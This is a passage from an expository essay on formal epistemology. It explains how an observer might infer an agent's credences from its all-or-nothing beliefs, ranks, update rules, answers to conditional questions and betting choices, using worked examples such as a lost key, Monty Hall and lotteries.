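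The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a rule that avoids this. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above the threshold t after the agent learns anything compatible with it. The agent believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. When t is one half, a proposition is stable exactly when each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined. This is because the evidence that lowers its probability most rules out all but one of the worlds in it and none of the worlds outside it.

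For the agent with credences of 0.5 in the desk, 0.3 in the car and 0.2 in the coat, "desk or car" is stable because 0.5 and 0.3 are each greater than 0.2, but "desk" is not stable because 0.5 is not greater than 0.3 + 0.2. In the lottery, no ticket is more probable than any other, so the only stable proposition is that some ticket will win.

Now suppose the agent learns "desk or car", which it already believes. Its credence in the desk rises to 0.625, and it comes to believe that the key is in the desk. An AGM agent could not do this, because under the inclusion postulate, learning something it already believes adds no new beliefs. Mierzewski (2025) uses a case like this in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* to show that no plausibility ordering of worlds can reproduce the stability rule.

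The conflict is an instance of what Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly call the tracking problem. An agent can get from its credences to its new beliefs in two ways. It can conditionalize and then apply the acceptance rule, or apply the rule first and then revise the resulting belief set. A revision method tracks conditionalization if both ways always give the same beliefs. Lin and Kelly proved that AGM revision cannot track conditionalization under any acceptance rule that meets some modest conditions.

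Their own solution drops both AGM and the stability rule. Instead, the agent rules out a world when some other world is more than q times as probable, for some fixed number q. Leitgeb later weakened the stability rule so that an agent's strongest belief must be stable but need not be the strongest stable proposition. This allows AGM revision, but credences and the threshold no longer determine what the agent believes. Mierzewski keeps the original stability rule and asks what kind of revision it produces when the agent conditionalizes.

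The result can look odd. In one of Mierzewski's examples, an agent knows that someone has drawn a ball from an urn with four red balls, three green and three blue. If it learns that the ball is green, it will believe that the ball is not blue. If it learns that the ball is not green, it will believe that the ball is red, and so not blue. But it does not believe this now, because the only stable proposition is "red, green or blue". An observer who assumed that agents already believe whatever they would believe either way would wrongly conclude that this agent believes the ball is not blue.

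### One plan, many probability functions

Ivy and Max both conditionalize and use the stability rule at a threshold of one half. Ivy's credences in the desk, the car and the coat are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Max's are 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01.

| Taken as given | Ivy's and Max's belief | Ivy's credence in it | Max's credence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tautology | Desk | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Desk or car | Desk | 0.667 | 0.556 |
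| Desk or coat | Desk | 0.857 | 0.982 |
| Car or coat | Car | 0.75 | 0.978 |

The only other evidence they could get identifies a single place, and both would then believe that place is the right one. They therefore have the same revision plan, even though Ivy thinks the desk is twice as likely as the car and Max thinks the two probabilities are fairly close.

Every regular function has this plan if it makes the desk more probable than the car and the coat together, and the car more probable than the coat. These functions make up one eighth of all the possibilities. We can picture the probability functions on three worlds as points in an equilateral triangle, with certainty of each world at a corner. The functions that give the desk more than 0.5 fill a smaller triangle with sides half as long, which is a quarter of the area, and the car is more probable than the coat in half of that. Within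 this eighth, the credence can lie strictly between 0.5 and 1 for the desk, 0 and 0.5 for the car, and 0 and 0.25 for the coat.

Some plans are more informative. The agent with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 believes only "desk or car" before it gets any evidence. Its other answers show that it considers the desk more likely than the car and the car more likely than the coat. Only one twenty-fourth of the credence functions fit this plan, and they all give the desk more than 1/3 and no more than 1/2. Leaving aside ties, three worlds allow twelve plans, of which six cover an eighth of the triangle each and six cover a twenty-fourth each.

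Mierzewski proves the general version. At threshold one half, a regular agent's entire revision plan follows from comparisons between the probability of a single world w and that of a set X of other worlds. An observer can make each comparison by asking whether the agent would believe w given that the true world is either w or in X. The agent would believe w exactly when w is more probable than X. With ten worlds there are 5,110 such comparisons, and two regular probability functions have the same plan exactly when they agree on all of them.

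The credence functions that fit a plan form a convex set, so any weighted average of Ivy's and Max's credences also fits the plan. This need not be true of the functions that fit an agent's current beliefs alone.

An observer who doesn't know the threshold has to find that out too. Ivy's plan would be the same for any threshold from 0.5 up to, but not including, 0.6, while Max's would stay the same only up to 0.55. At a threshold of 0.58, Ivy would still believe that the key is in the desk, but Max would not. The observer can sometimes tell from the answers alone that the threshold is above one half. Suppose an agent suspends judgement given "desk or car" and given "car or coat", but believes "desk" given "desk or coat". At a threshold of one half, it would suspend judgement between two places only if they were equally probable. The desk and the coat would then be equally probable as well,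 and the agent would not believe "desk" given "desk or coat". At a threshold of 2/3, credences of 4/7 for the desk, 2/7 for the car and 1/7 for the coat give exactly these answers.

The acceptance rule matters as much as the threshold. If Ivy and Max used Lin and Kelly's rule with q = 1.5, Ivy would rule out the car because she thinks the desk is twice as probable, but Max would not because he thinks the desk is only 1.25 times as probable.

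### Which plans could come from a probability function?

Mierzewski's representation theorem gives conditions for checking whether any probability function lies behind the answers. A revision plan meets them exactly when some regular probability function produces it by conditionalization and the stability rule with a threshold of one half.

Four of the conditions concern only beliefs. The agent never has contradictory beliefs. It always believes its evidence. If further evidence is compatible with its beliefs, it keeps them and may add others. Finally, if its strongest belief is X given "A or X", and Y given "A or Y", then it believes "X or Y" given "A, X or Y", and the same holds for longer lists.

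These four conditions do not guarantee that a probability function could produce the agent's plan. Suppose an agent believes "desk" given "desk or car", "car" given "car or coat", and "coat" given "coat or desk". With no evidence, it believes only that the key is in one of the three places. This plan satisfies all four conditions, but it would require the desk to be more probable than the car, the car more probable than the coat, and the coat more probable than the desk, which is impossible.

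The fifth condition, a cancellation axiom that goes back to the logician Dana Scott, excludes such cases. Write down two lists of propositions, such as

desk, car, coat

car, coat, desk.

Two equally long lists of propositions, one written above the other, are balanced if every world appears equally often in both. The probabilities in balanced lists have the same total, so the entries in the upper list cannot all be at least as probable as the entries below them if one is strictly more probable. Scott's condition forbids any set of answers that would require this. It works because any inconsistent system of linear inequalities can be combined so that the variables cancel and leave a contradiction. Mierzewski extends the theorem to every threshold that is a fraction by counting some appearances more heavily than others.

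When the conditions hold, every function that solves the inequalities fits, and the theorem does not determine which one is the agent's. For Ivy and Max, these functions make up the whole eighth of the triangle. The theorem also assumes the stability rule, so an agent that fails the conditions might still have coherent credences but turn them into beliefs by a different rule.

### Comparing every pair of propositions

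The stability rule reveals comparisons with a single world on one side. A more cooperative agent might say which of any two propositions is more likely. In the 1930s de Finetti asked when such an ordering comes from a probability function. The natural requirements are that the ordering is complete and transitive, that nothing is less likely than a contradiction, that a tautology is more likely than a contradiction, and that a comparison never changes when the same possibility, overlapping neither side, is added to both.

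The mathematicians Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that these requirements are enough for up to four worlds but not for five. We can build an ordering of the kind they found by giving five worlds v, w, x, y and z weights of 39, 9, 20, 29 and 60, ordering all propositions by total weight, and then reversing only the last comparison in this table.

| Judged more likely | Judged less likely | Weights |
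|---|---|---|
| v | w or y | 39 and 38 |
| x or y | v or w | 49 and 48 |
| w or z | v or y | 69 and 68 |
| v, w or y | x or z | 77 and 80 |

The new ordering is still transitive, because no other proposition has a weight from 77 to 80. It also satisfies the rule about adding the same possibility to both sides, because the two reversed propositions together cover all five worlds, leaving nothing to add. But each column contains v, w and y twice and x and z once. Any probability function would therefore give the columns the same total, so none can match all four judgements. An agent could make these judgements without breaking any of the natural requirements, and the observer would have no function to recover. Kraft, Pratt, Seidenberg and Scott showed that adding cancellation to the requirements guarantees that such a function exists.

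Even when an ordering of finitely many propositions comes from a probability function, it usually fits a range of such functions, as it did for the agent with the lost key. The observer cannot count on finding enough ties in the ordering to determine every credence.

The statistician Leonard Savage found a condition which ensures that exactly one probability function fits the agent's likelihood ordering, provided the ordering also meets the natural requirements. Whenever the agent thinks B more likely than A, it must be able to divide all the possibilities into finitely many cells, each so unlikely that adding it to A would still leave A less likely than B. The cells have to become finer as A and B get closer in likelihood, so the condition requires infinitely many worlds.

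A coin can replace a spinner with sectors of different sizes, and the observer doesn't have to assume anything about the agent's credences in the outcomes. Suppose the agent's own comparisons make all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses equally likely. If it thinks the car is more likely than any 307 of them together but less likely than any 308, its credence in the car is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the range further, and only one number can lie in all the ranges.

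An observer who hears only outright beliefs can use a coin as well. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and records whether this took one toss, two tosses or more. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and we assume Ivy and Max know this and think the coin has nothing to do with the key. The observer asks them what they would believe given that either the key is in the desk and the coin took one toss, or the key is in the car and the coin took one or two tosses.

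For Ivy, the desk alternative has probability 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 and the car alternatives have 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225, so she believes the key is in the desk. For Max, the probabilities are 0.275 and 0.33, so he does not. By recording longer runs of tosses and varying which ones to include, the observer can find the ratio between any two of their credences to any desired precision. All-or-nothing answers can therefore be almost as informative as numbers when a suitable random device is available.

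But introducing the coin also changes what the agents believe. There are now nine worlds, and Ivy's credence in the most likely one is 0.3. No proposition that leaves out any of the nine worlds is stable, so without evidence she no longer believes that the key is in the desk, even though her credence in it is still 0.6. Under the stability rule, what an agent believes depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. An observer using this method has to know that Ivy is thinking about the coin when she answers questions about it, but may not have been when she said where the key was.

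### Giving up beliefs one after another

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory describes all-or-nothing belief without starting from probabilities. A ranking function gives each world a degree of disbelief, called its rank. At least one world has rank 0, and a higher rank means firmer disbelief. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true, and the agent believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0.

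An agent's beliefs after a single revision depend only on the order of the ranks. Matthias Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, showed that an observer can recover much more by watching the agent give up several beliefs in a row. Contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. To contract by A, the agent lowers the ranks of all the worlds where A is false by the same amount, until the lowest of them reaches 0.

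Suppose Lee and Kim both believe that the key is in the desk. Both disbelieve most firmly that it is in the shed, less firmly that it is in the coat, and least firmly that it is in the car. The observer asks each of them to give up the belief that the key is in the desk or the coat, and then the belief that it is in the desk or the car.

| Ranks of desk, car, coat, shed | Lee | Kim |
|---|---|---|
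| At the start | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| After giving up "desk or coat" | 0, 0, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 3 |
| After giving up "desk or car" | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Lee now believes the key is in the desk, the car or the shed, while Kim believes it is in the desk, the car or the coat. No single revision or contraction would have distinguished Lee from Kim, because their ranks started in the same order. The two contractions together show whether the rank of the shed is lower than the sum of the ranks of the car and the coat. The shed has rank 4 for both of them, and the sum is 5 for Lee and 3 for Kim.

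With a rich enough set of propositions, comparisons like this determine all the ranks up to the choice of a unit. Doubling every rank would leave all the answers the same. Four worlds are too few for this, because each contraction that has any effect brings at least one more world down to rank 0. After at most three such contractions, there are no beliefs left to give up, so only finitely many patterns of answers are possible.

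Hild and Spohn's result is more encouraging than most results about probabilities, but the numbers it recovers are degrees of disbelief, not credences. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities add up, so many unlikely possibilities can be likely together. By contrast, a disjunction is disbelieved exactly as firmly as the least disbelieved of its members, however many there are. An agent who believes of each lottery ticket that it will lose must therefore also believe that no ticket will win.

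Ranks behave more like orders of magnitude. If ε is infinitesimal, we can think of rank 1 as a probability of about ε and rank 2 as about ε², ignoring any ordinary number in front. That also explains why we can choose the unit freely, since replacing ε with ε² would double every rank. But Ada and Ben differ only in the ordinary numbers in front. Ada's credences in the car and the coat can be 0.9ε and 0.1ε, and Ben's 0.1ε and 0.9ε, which makes all four ranks equal to 1. An observer who measured their ranks perfectly still wouldn't know which of them would look in the car first.

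## What if the agent's rule for revising beliefs is unknown?

Chaining ratios works because conditionalization preserves the proportions among the worlds that remain possible. Other update rules can change those proportions. Suppose the agent with the lost key learns that the key is not in the desk and updates by imaging, which moves the desk's 0.5 to the nearest remaining place, the coat. An observer who assumes conditionalization will see credences of 0.3 for the car and 0.7 for the coat, and infer that the earlier car-to-coat ratio was 3 to 7, when it was actually 3 to 2.

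Asking more questions and checking that the ratios agree often exposes the mistake, but not always. Suppose the coat hangs between the desk and the car, closer to the desk. The coat is then the nearest alternative to both the desk and the car, and the desk is the nearest alternative to the coat.

| What the agent learns | Desk | Car | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the desk | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Not in the coat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
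| Not in the car | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three rows fit the ratio 7 to 3 to 7, so the observer will infer credences of 0.412, 0.176 and 0.412. No further question of this kind will reveal a problem. Asking what the agent thinks now, before it learns anything, would reveal it.

Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, study a broader form of imaging, in which an excluded world can divide its credence among several others. Conditionalization is a special case that divides the desk's 0.5 between the car and the coat in the ratio of their existing credences, 3 to 2. If the observer assumes only that the agent divides the credence somehow, the answers give upper limits on the agent's original credences, because no remaining world can lose credence. From the table, these limits are 0.5 for the desk, 0.3 for the car and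 0.5 for the coat. Since the three credences add up to 1, the desk and the coat must each have at least 0.2.

### Trading the prior against the rule

A similar problem arises with just two hypotheses. The odds on H are P(H) / P(not H), and the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, discuss a rule from a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether, which can give too much or too little weight to the prior credence and to the evidence:

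new log-odds = α × prior log-odds + β × log likelihood ratio.

Conditionalization sets both α and β to 1. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use a similar model to describe four common biases. Underweighting the prior is base-rate neglect, and overweighting it is confirmation bias. Underweighting the evidence is underreaction, and overweighting it is overreaction.

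Suppose one agent has a prior of 0.60 and an α of 1, and another has a prior of 0.692 and an α of 0.5. The first agent's prior odds are 1.5. The second's are 2.25, but its α halves the log-odds, which means taking the square root of the odds, and this gives 1.5 again. If the two agents have the same β, they will have the same credence after any single piece of evidence. For instance, with β at 1 and a likelihood ratio of 4, both reach odds of 6, or a credence of 0.857.

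An observer can tell the two agents apart by asking for their credences before they get any evidence. The wording matters because an agent asked for its credence "given a tautology" might treat the tautology as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 and apply its usual rule. The second agent would then answer 0.60, the same as the first. The observer has to ask what the agent thinks now, and assume that it can report its credence without first reweighting it.

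The observer can also try to tell the agents apart by giving them two pieces of evidence of known strength, one after the other. After a second piece with a likelihood ratio of 4, the first agent's credence is 0.96 and the second's is 0.907. This assumes that the agents agree with the observer about the strength of the evidence. Without that assumption, the observer can't distinguish a likelihood ratio of 4 with a β of 1 from a ratio of 16 with a β of 0.5. The method also assumes that each agent uses its credence after the first piece as its prior for the second. In an experiment by Sarnoff, participants instead processed the signals together. If these two agents did that, both would reach 0.96, and the observer still couldn't tell them apart.

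Cripps, in *Divisible Updating*, studies rules that give the same result however the agent divides up its evidence. These rules need not be Bayesian, but each is equivalent to Bayesian updating on a transformed scale. Suppose an agent says 0.60, hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and then says 0.75. It may be underreacting, with an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. Or it may have a hidden credence, which Cripps calls a "shadow belief", of 0.692, update it correctly to 0.9, and halve the log-odds whenever it reports a number. Both descriptions fit everything the agent says, so even a direct report of its present credence doesn't show which is correct.

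### Learning without becoming certain

Conditionalization also requires the agent to have become certain of some proposition, and there may be no such proposition. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes someone who is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes about 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud, but cannot say which features of the sound caused the change.

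Jeffrey's rule handles such cases. The experience changes the credences in the cells B of some partition, and the credences conditional on each cell stay the same:

P′(A) = the sum over all cells B of P(A | B) × P′(B).

If a glance into a dark drawer lowers the agent's credence in the desk from 0.5 to 0.1, its credences in the car and the coat rise to 0.54 and 0.36, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. An observer can therefore still chain ratios within a cell, but has to know what the cells are. Jeffrey points out that with finitely many worlds, any change of credence formally fits the rule if every world is its own cell, so even the imaging agent's change would fit.

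One could instead enlarge the set of worlds to include every sound the listener might hear, and conditionalize on the sound. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, think this often involves a good deal of fiction. Their example is the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who once got a phone call about a job from someone with a very thick accent. He thought he was probably being offered the post, but was unsure enough to phone someone else to check. He almost certainly had no prior credences about the exact sounds he heard.

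Agents can also learn new conditional credences. For example, someone might learn that flooding is more likely if it rains than they had thought, without learning anything about the chance of rain. Dietrich and colleagues compare four rules for revising beliefs.

| Rule | What the agent learns | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | B is true | Credences given B |
| Jeffrey's rule | New credences in the cells of a partition | Credences given each cell |
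| Dual-Jeffrey rule | New credences in everything, given each cell | Credences in the cells |
| Adams's rule | New credences in the cells of one partition, given each cell of another | Credences in the cells of the second partition, and credences given each overlap of the two |

Adams's rule is the more general of the last two. If B ranges over the first partition and C over the second, the new credence in A is the sum of P(A | B and C) × P′(B | C) × P(C). With finitely many worlds, the dual-Jeffrey rule is the special case where each B is a single world.

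All four rules follow from two axioms. Responsiveness requires the new credences to fit what the agent has learned. Conservativeness requires the agent to keep any conditional credence that the new information does not constrain, meaning that this credence could still take any value from 0 to 1 with the agent's other credences held fixed. Dietrich and colleagues prove that each rule is the only one that satisfies both axioms for the kind of information it covers.

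The clause about holding the rest fixed is essential. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that Richard is wearing a jacket and certain that he wears one only when he goes out. It then learns that the probability that he has gone out is 0.9. It could keep either of its earlier opinions, but not both, because together they imply that this probability is at least 0.95. No agent could satisfy a stronger axiom that required it to keep both.

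Imaging violates conservativeness. Learning that the key is not in the desk gives no information about how likely the car is given "car or coat", yet imaging changes this credence from 0.6 to 0.3. Minimum relative entropy updating also violates conservativeness. It chooses the new function that diverges least from the old one by a measure from information theory. Grünwald and Halpern, who criticise this method, give an example in which Judy Benjamin is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area. Adams's rule leaves her credence that she is in Blue territory at 0.5, but minimum relative entropy updating raises it to about 0.533. An observer who heard 0.533 could not tell whether Judy used minimum relative entropy updating,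 or used one of the other rules and took the message as a sign that she was in Blue territory.

### Learning more than the sentence says

As with the friend's hint about the key, an agent may learn more from a message than its content. In the Monty Hall puzzle, there is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant who thinks the doors equally likely picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the others. Let q be the probability that he would choose door 3 in that case. The contestant's credence in door 1 should now be

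q / (1 + q).

This is 1/3 if the host chooses at random, 1/2 if he always opens door 3 when he can, and 0 if he opens it only when he has to. An observer who hears 1/3 and thinks the contestant learned only that the car is not behind door 3 will infer that the contestant initially considered door 2 twice as likely as door 1. The answer depends on the product of q and the prior odds of door 1 against door 2, so the observer needs to know one to recover the other.

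Grünwald and Halpern prove that conditioning on the content of what one is told is guaranteed to be right, whatever the agent's credences, only if no two of the things the agent might be told can be true together. This is a problem for an observer, because the answers from a single partition do not reveal how likely the agent thinks each cell is. But Grünwald and Halpern also describe a procedure that makes conditioning right even when the possible messages overlap: choose a partition at random, independently of which world is actual, and tell the agent which of its cells is true. If a key may be in a desk, a coat, a car or a shed, the observer could toss a coin to choose between revealing whether the key is indoors and revealing whether it is somewhere locked. The agent would have to know that the choice depended only on the coin.

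### Why an "if" question may not elicit a conditional credence

Instead of sending messages, the observer can ask hypothetical questions, such as "If the key isn't in the desk, is it in the car?" The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that people answer such questions by hypothetically adding the condition to their beliefs and then judging whether the rest is true. This is now called the Ramsey test. If the agent does this by conditionalizing, its answer to "If E, is H true?" will be P(H | E). Ernest Adams held that we find "if E, then H" assertable to the degree that P(H | E) is high. The simplest explanation would be that the sentence expresses a proposition whose probability always equals P(H | E).

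The result by David Lewis mentioned earlier, which dates from 1976, rules this out except in trivial cases. We can follow the argument with "if the key is in the desk or the car, it is in the desk". The agent's conditional credence is 0.625, so the proposal says that this is also its credence in the sentence. Now consider what would happen if the agent learned where it stood on the desk. If it learned that the key was in the desk, its conditional credence would become 1. If it learned that the key was not there, its conditional credence would become 0. The proposal says that its credence in the sentence would be the same in each case. But the agent's present credence in any proposition is the average of these two later values, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is:

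1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The sentence would have to have probabilities of both 0.625 and 0.5. In general, the proposal implies that P(H | E) = P(H).

Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answers two objections. The first is that some propositions could not be an agent's total evidence. "Not in the desk", for example, might be too unspecific. Lewis shows that the argument still holds with any finite partition of possible evidence. The second is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence. Lewis accepts this, at least for the sake of argument, and proves a further version for agents that follow Jeffrey's rule.

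The argument assumes that "if" sentences keep the same meaning when the agent's beliefs change. *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) drops this assumption and shows that credences in "if" sentences can consistently match conditional credences, provided that the meaning of "if" depends on which evidence is salient. An observer could then read each answer as a conditional credence, but should not treat answers given before and after new evidence as opinions about the same proposition.

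Another proposal is that an "if" sentence is neither true nor false when its condition is false. Its probability could then be the probability that it is true given that it is either true or false, which equals P(H | E). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that on this proposal a sentence such as "if it rains we'll stay in, and if it doesn't we'll go out" could never be true, because one of its two conditions must be false. He regards many such sentences as clearly true.

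How the agent reads "if" can make a large difference, for example in "if the key isn't in the desk, it's in the car" when the coat is nearest to the desk.

| What the agent reports | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Conditional credence | 0.6 |
| Credence that the key is in the desk or the car (the simplest "if") | 0.8 |
| Credence that the key is in the car in the nearest world where it isn't in the desk | 0.3 |

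The last answer is the same as the result of imaging. Questions about what would have happened, like the one about Kennedy, invite this reading. Lewis introduced imaging while looking for an update rule that does match the probability of a conditional. If the car and coat worlds are equally near to the desk world, a conditional of this kind is true in the desk world only if its consequent is true in both of the others. The agent then gives "it's in the car" 0.3 and "it's in the coat" 0.2, although it is certain that the key is in one or the other if it isn't in the desk. Flaminio and colleagues prove that such answers form a belief function, a more general measure in which the parts can add up to less than the whole. An observer could tell from this shortfall that the answers were not conditional credences.

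Even a genuine conditional credence may not predict what the agent would think if it learned the condition. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, imagines saying "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." This prediction could be reasonable, since a KGB able to install a president could presumably also control the news. But anyone who learned that Reagan worked for the KGB would also learn that they believed it, and would have to give up the prediction.

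### Testing the rule without knowing the right prior

An observer can test whether an agent updates as a Bayesian by watching its credence change, even without knowing how strong the evidence is or what the agent ought to have believed at the start. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

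Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports their credence that both will land heads, which starts at 0.25. If the first toss lands tails, the credence falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss lands heads, the credence rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

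The equality holds because, when a credence changes from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

A Bayesian's expected future credence equals their present one, so the average of p − p′ is zero. The test misses some violations of this, because the formula's first factor is zero when p is 0.5. Someone who always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would therefore pass.

A single record is sometimes enough to reject Bayesian updating. If a credence starts at 0.5 and eventually reaches certainty, a Bayesian has at most a 5 per cent chance of a total movement (the sum of the squared changes in credence) above 2.07. There is no comparable test for too little movement. A Bayesian's credence that a politician will get through a campaign without a gaffe can rise steadily in steps so small that the total movement is as close to zero as we like.

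Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In the simplest version of Augenblick and Rabin's model, both base-rate neglect and overreaction produce excess movement, so we can't tell a low α from a high β by this result alone.

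The test also assumes that the agent's starting credences match the true frequencies, though the observer need not know those frequencies. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.25 to events that happen half the time, and learns each outcome in a single step. It updates correctly, but its average movement is 0.3125 while its uncertainty falls by 0.1875.

### How much behaviour can Bayesian updating explain?

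If the observer drops that assumption and places no limit on what the agent might think about its evidence, the observer can test almost nothing. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that any behaviour in an experiment is then consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. As Noor and Yang describe the result, a change of beliefs is consistent with Bayes's rule whenever the prior is a weighted average of the possible later credence functions, with a positive weight on each. Van Fraassen and Halpern propose a similar averaging requirement as a general constraint on changes of opinion, and note that it allows conditionalization but doesn't require it.

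The imaging agent shows how little this excludes. Suppose the observer has seen only its responses to "not in the desk" and "not in the coat", which are (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) for the desk, the car and the coat. The prior is an average of the two:

2/7 × (0, 0.3, 0.7) + 5/7 × (0.7, 0.3, 0) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

A Bayesian could give exactly these answers if it thought it was in something like the Monty Hall puzzle. It might believe that a friend always truthfully rules out either the desk or the coat, never the car, and that if the key is in the car, the friend rules out the desk with probability 2/7 and the coat with probability 5/7. On hearing "not in the desk", the agent gives the car a weight of 0.3 × 2/7 and the coat a weight of 0.2, which normalize to credences of 0.3 for the car and 0.7 for the coat.

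The observer could check this explanation by asking the agent how likely it thinks each message is. If the agent doesn't expect to hear "not in the desk" with probability 2/7, the explanation fails. Noor and Yang cite work by the economists Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser on when such forecasts and an agent's beliefs are jointly consistent with Bayesian updating. Shmaya and Yariv find that standard updating also becomes testable again if the experimenter limits what participants could reasonably assume, for example by generating the information in front of them.

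Noor and Yang suggest another test, for agents that may not trust the source. Suppose a relative asks for money with probability 2/3 if they need it and 1/3 if they don't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so an agent that trusts the messages and starts with a credence of 0.5 that the person needs money should end up at 0.667 in both. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a message comes from a scammer, who always asks for money. Its credence will then rise to 0.663 for the relative but only 0.502 for the acquaintance, because a scam is a much better explanation of a request that an acquaintance would so rarely make.

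Grether's rule cannot produce this difference, since it depends only on the likelihood ratio. The observer can therefore distinguish distrust from misweighting by making a message rarer without changing the ratio, but must know the probabilities the agent was told. Distrust may be common. In an experiment by Hu that Noor and Yang cite, 95 per cent of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information they received.

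Other explanations can be harder to tell apart. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, attributes departures from Bayesian updating to agents having several priors instead of one. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) prove that their model of "inertial updating" is behaviourally equivalent to an earlier model by Pietro Ortoleva, in which an agent reconsiders its prior after sufficiently unlikely evidence. An observer therefore could not tell from any record of the agent's choices which of the two models describes how it revises its beliefs, even if the observer knew what the agent wanted.

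## Can choices separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer its credences from its choices instead of relying on the credences it states. Usually, though, the observer has to infer both the credences and the desires from the same choices.

### Deriving credences from bets

Frank Ramsey described a way to separate belief from desire using choices in 1926. Suppose an agent would rather have £100 than nothing. The observer looks for a proposition that makes the agent indifferent between two bets, one that pays £100 if the proposition is true and one that pays £100 if it is false. If the agent doesn't care about the proposition for its own sake, its credence in it must be 0.5. The observer can now use the proposition to measure desires. If the agent values a £100 bet on it at £30, then £30 is worth half as much to the agent as £100.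 If the agent also values a £100 bet on rain at £30, its credence in rain is 0.5.

De Finetti read credences directly from betting rates without measuring desires, so he would have put the credence in rain at 0.3. Wakker shows that this can go wrong when an agent dislikes risk. Such an agent might have a credence of 0.5 in some event but value a million-dollar bet on it at $300,000, and a million-dollar bet against it at $300,000 too. Read as credences, these rates add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Wakker measures utility, the value the agent places on an outcome, by looking at trade-offs. Suppose winning $20 instead of $10 if a patient has flu would exactly make up for some loss if the patient has another disease, and winning $35 instead of $20 would make up for the same loss. Then the agent values the two improvements equally. This method doesn't need a proposition with a credence of 0.5, and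 it works even when there are only a few worlds.

Savage compared bets that have the same prize. An agent that would rather win £100 if it rains than if it stays dry counts as thinking rain more likely. Savage then proved a representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. A bet's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. Only one probability function fits the preferences, provided that each prize is worth the same to the agent in every state (the usual term for a world in decision theory). Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, points out that Savage's axioms do not imply this condition and that no choice between bets can test it.

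### Trading credence against utility

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in rain and values every pound equally, whatever the weather. An observer could instead describe it as having credence 0.8 in rain and still predict the same choices. To do so, the observer multiplies the utility of money in each state by the old credence divided by the new one. Money is then worth 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as much in rain, and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as much in dry weather.

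| Bet | Expected utility with credence 0.5 in rain | Expected utility with credence 0.8 in rain |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 = 5 |
| £10 if it stays dry | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5 |
| £6 either way | 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |

On the new description, the agent expects rain but finds money four times as useful in dry weather, perhaps because it sells umbrellas and already earns well when it rains.

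The same substitution works for any number of worlds. If u(w) is the utility of what a bet pays in world w, then

sum of Q(w) × [P(w)/Q(w)] × u(w) = sum of P(w) × u(w).

If P is regular, Q can be any other regular function. An observer who sees every choice a regular agent would make between bets therefore knows nothing about its credences beyond what it is certain of.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the problem with a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, and a decision theorist tries to find it by offering him bets. His betting choices depend on how his wife's death would affect him.

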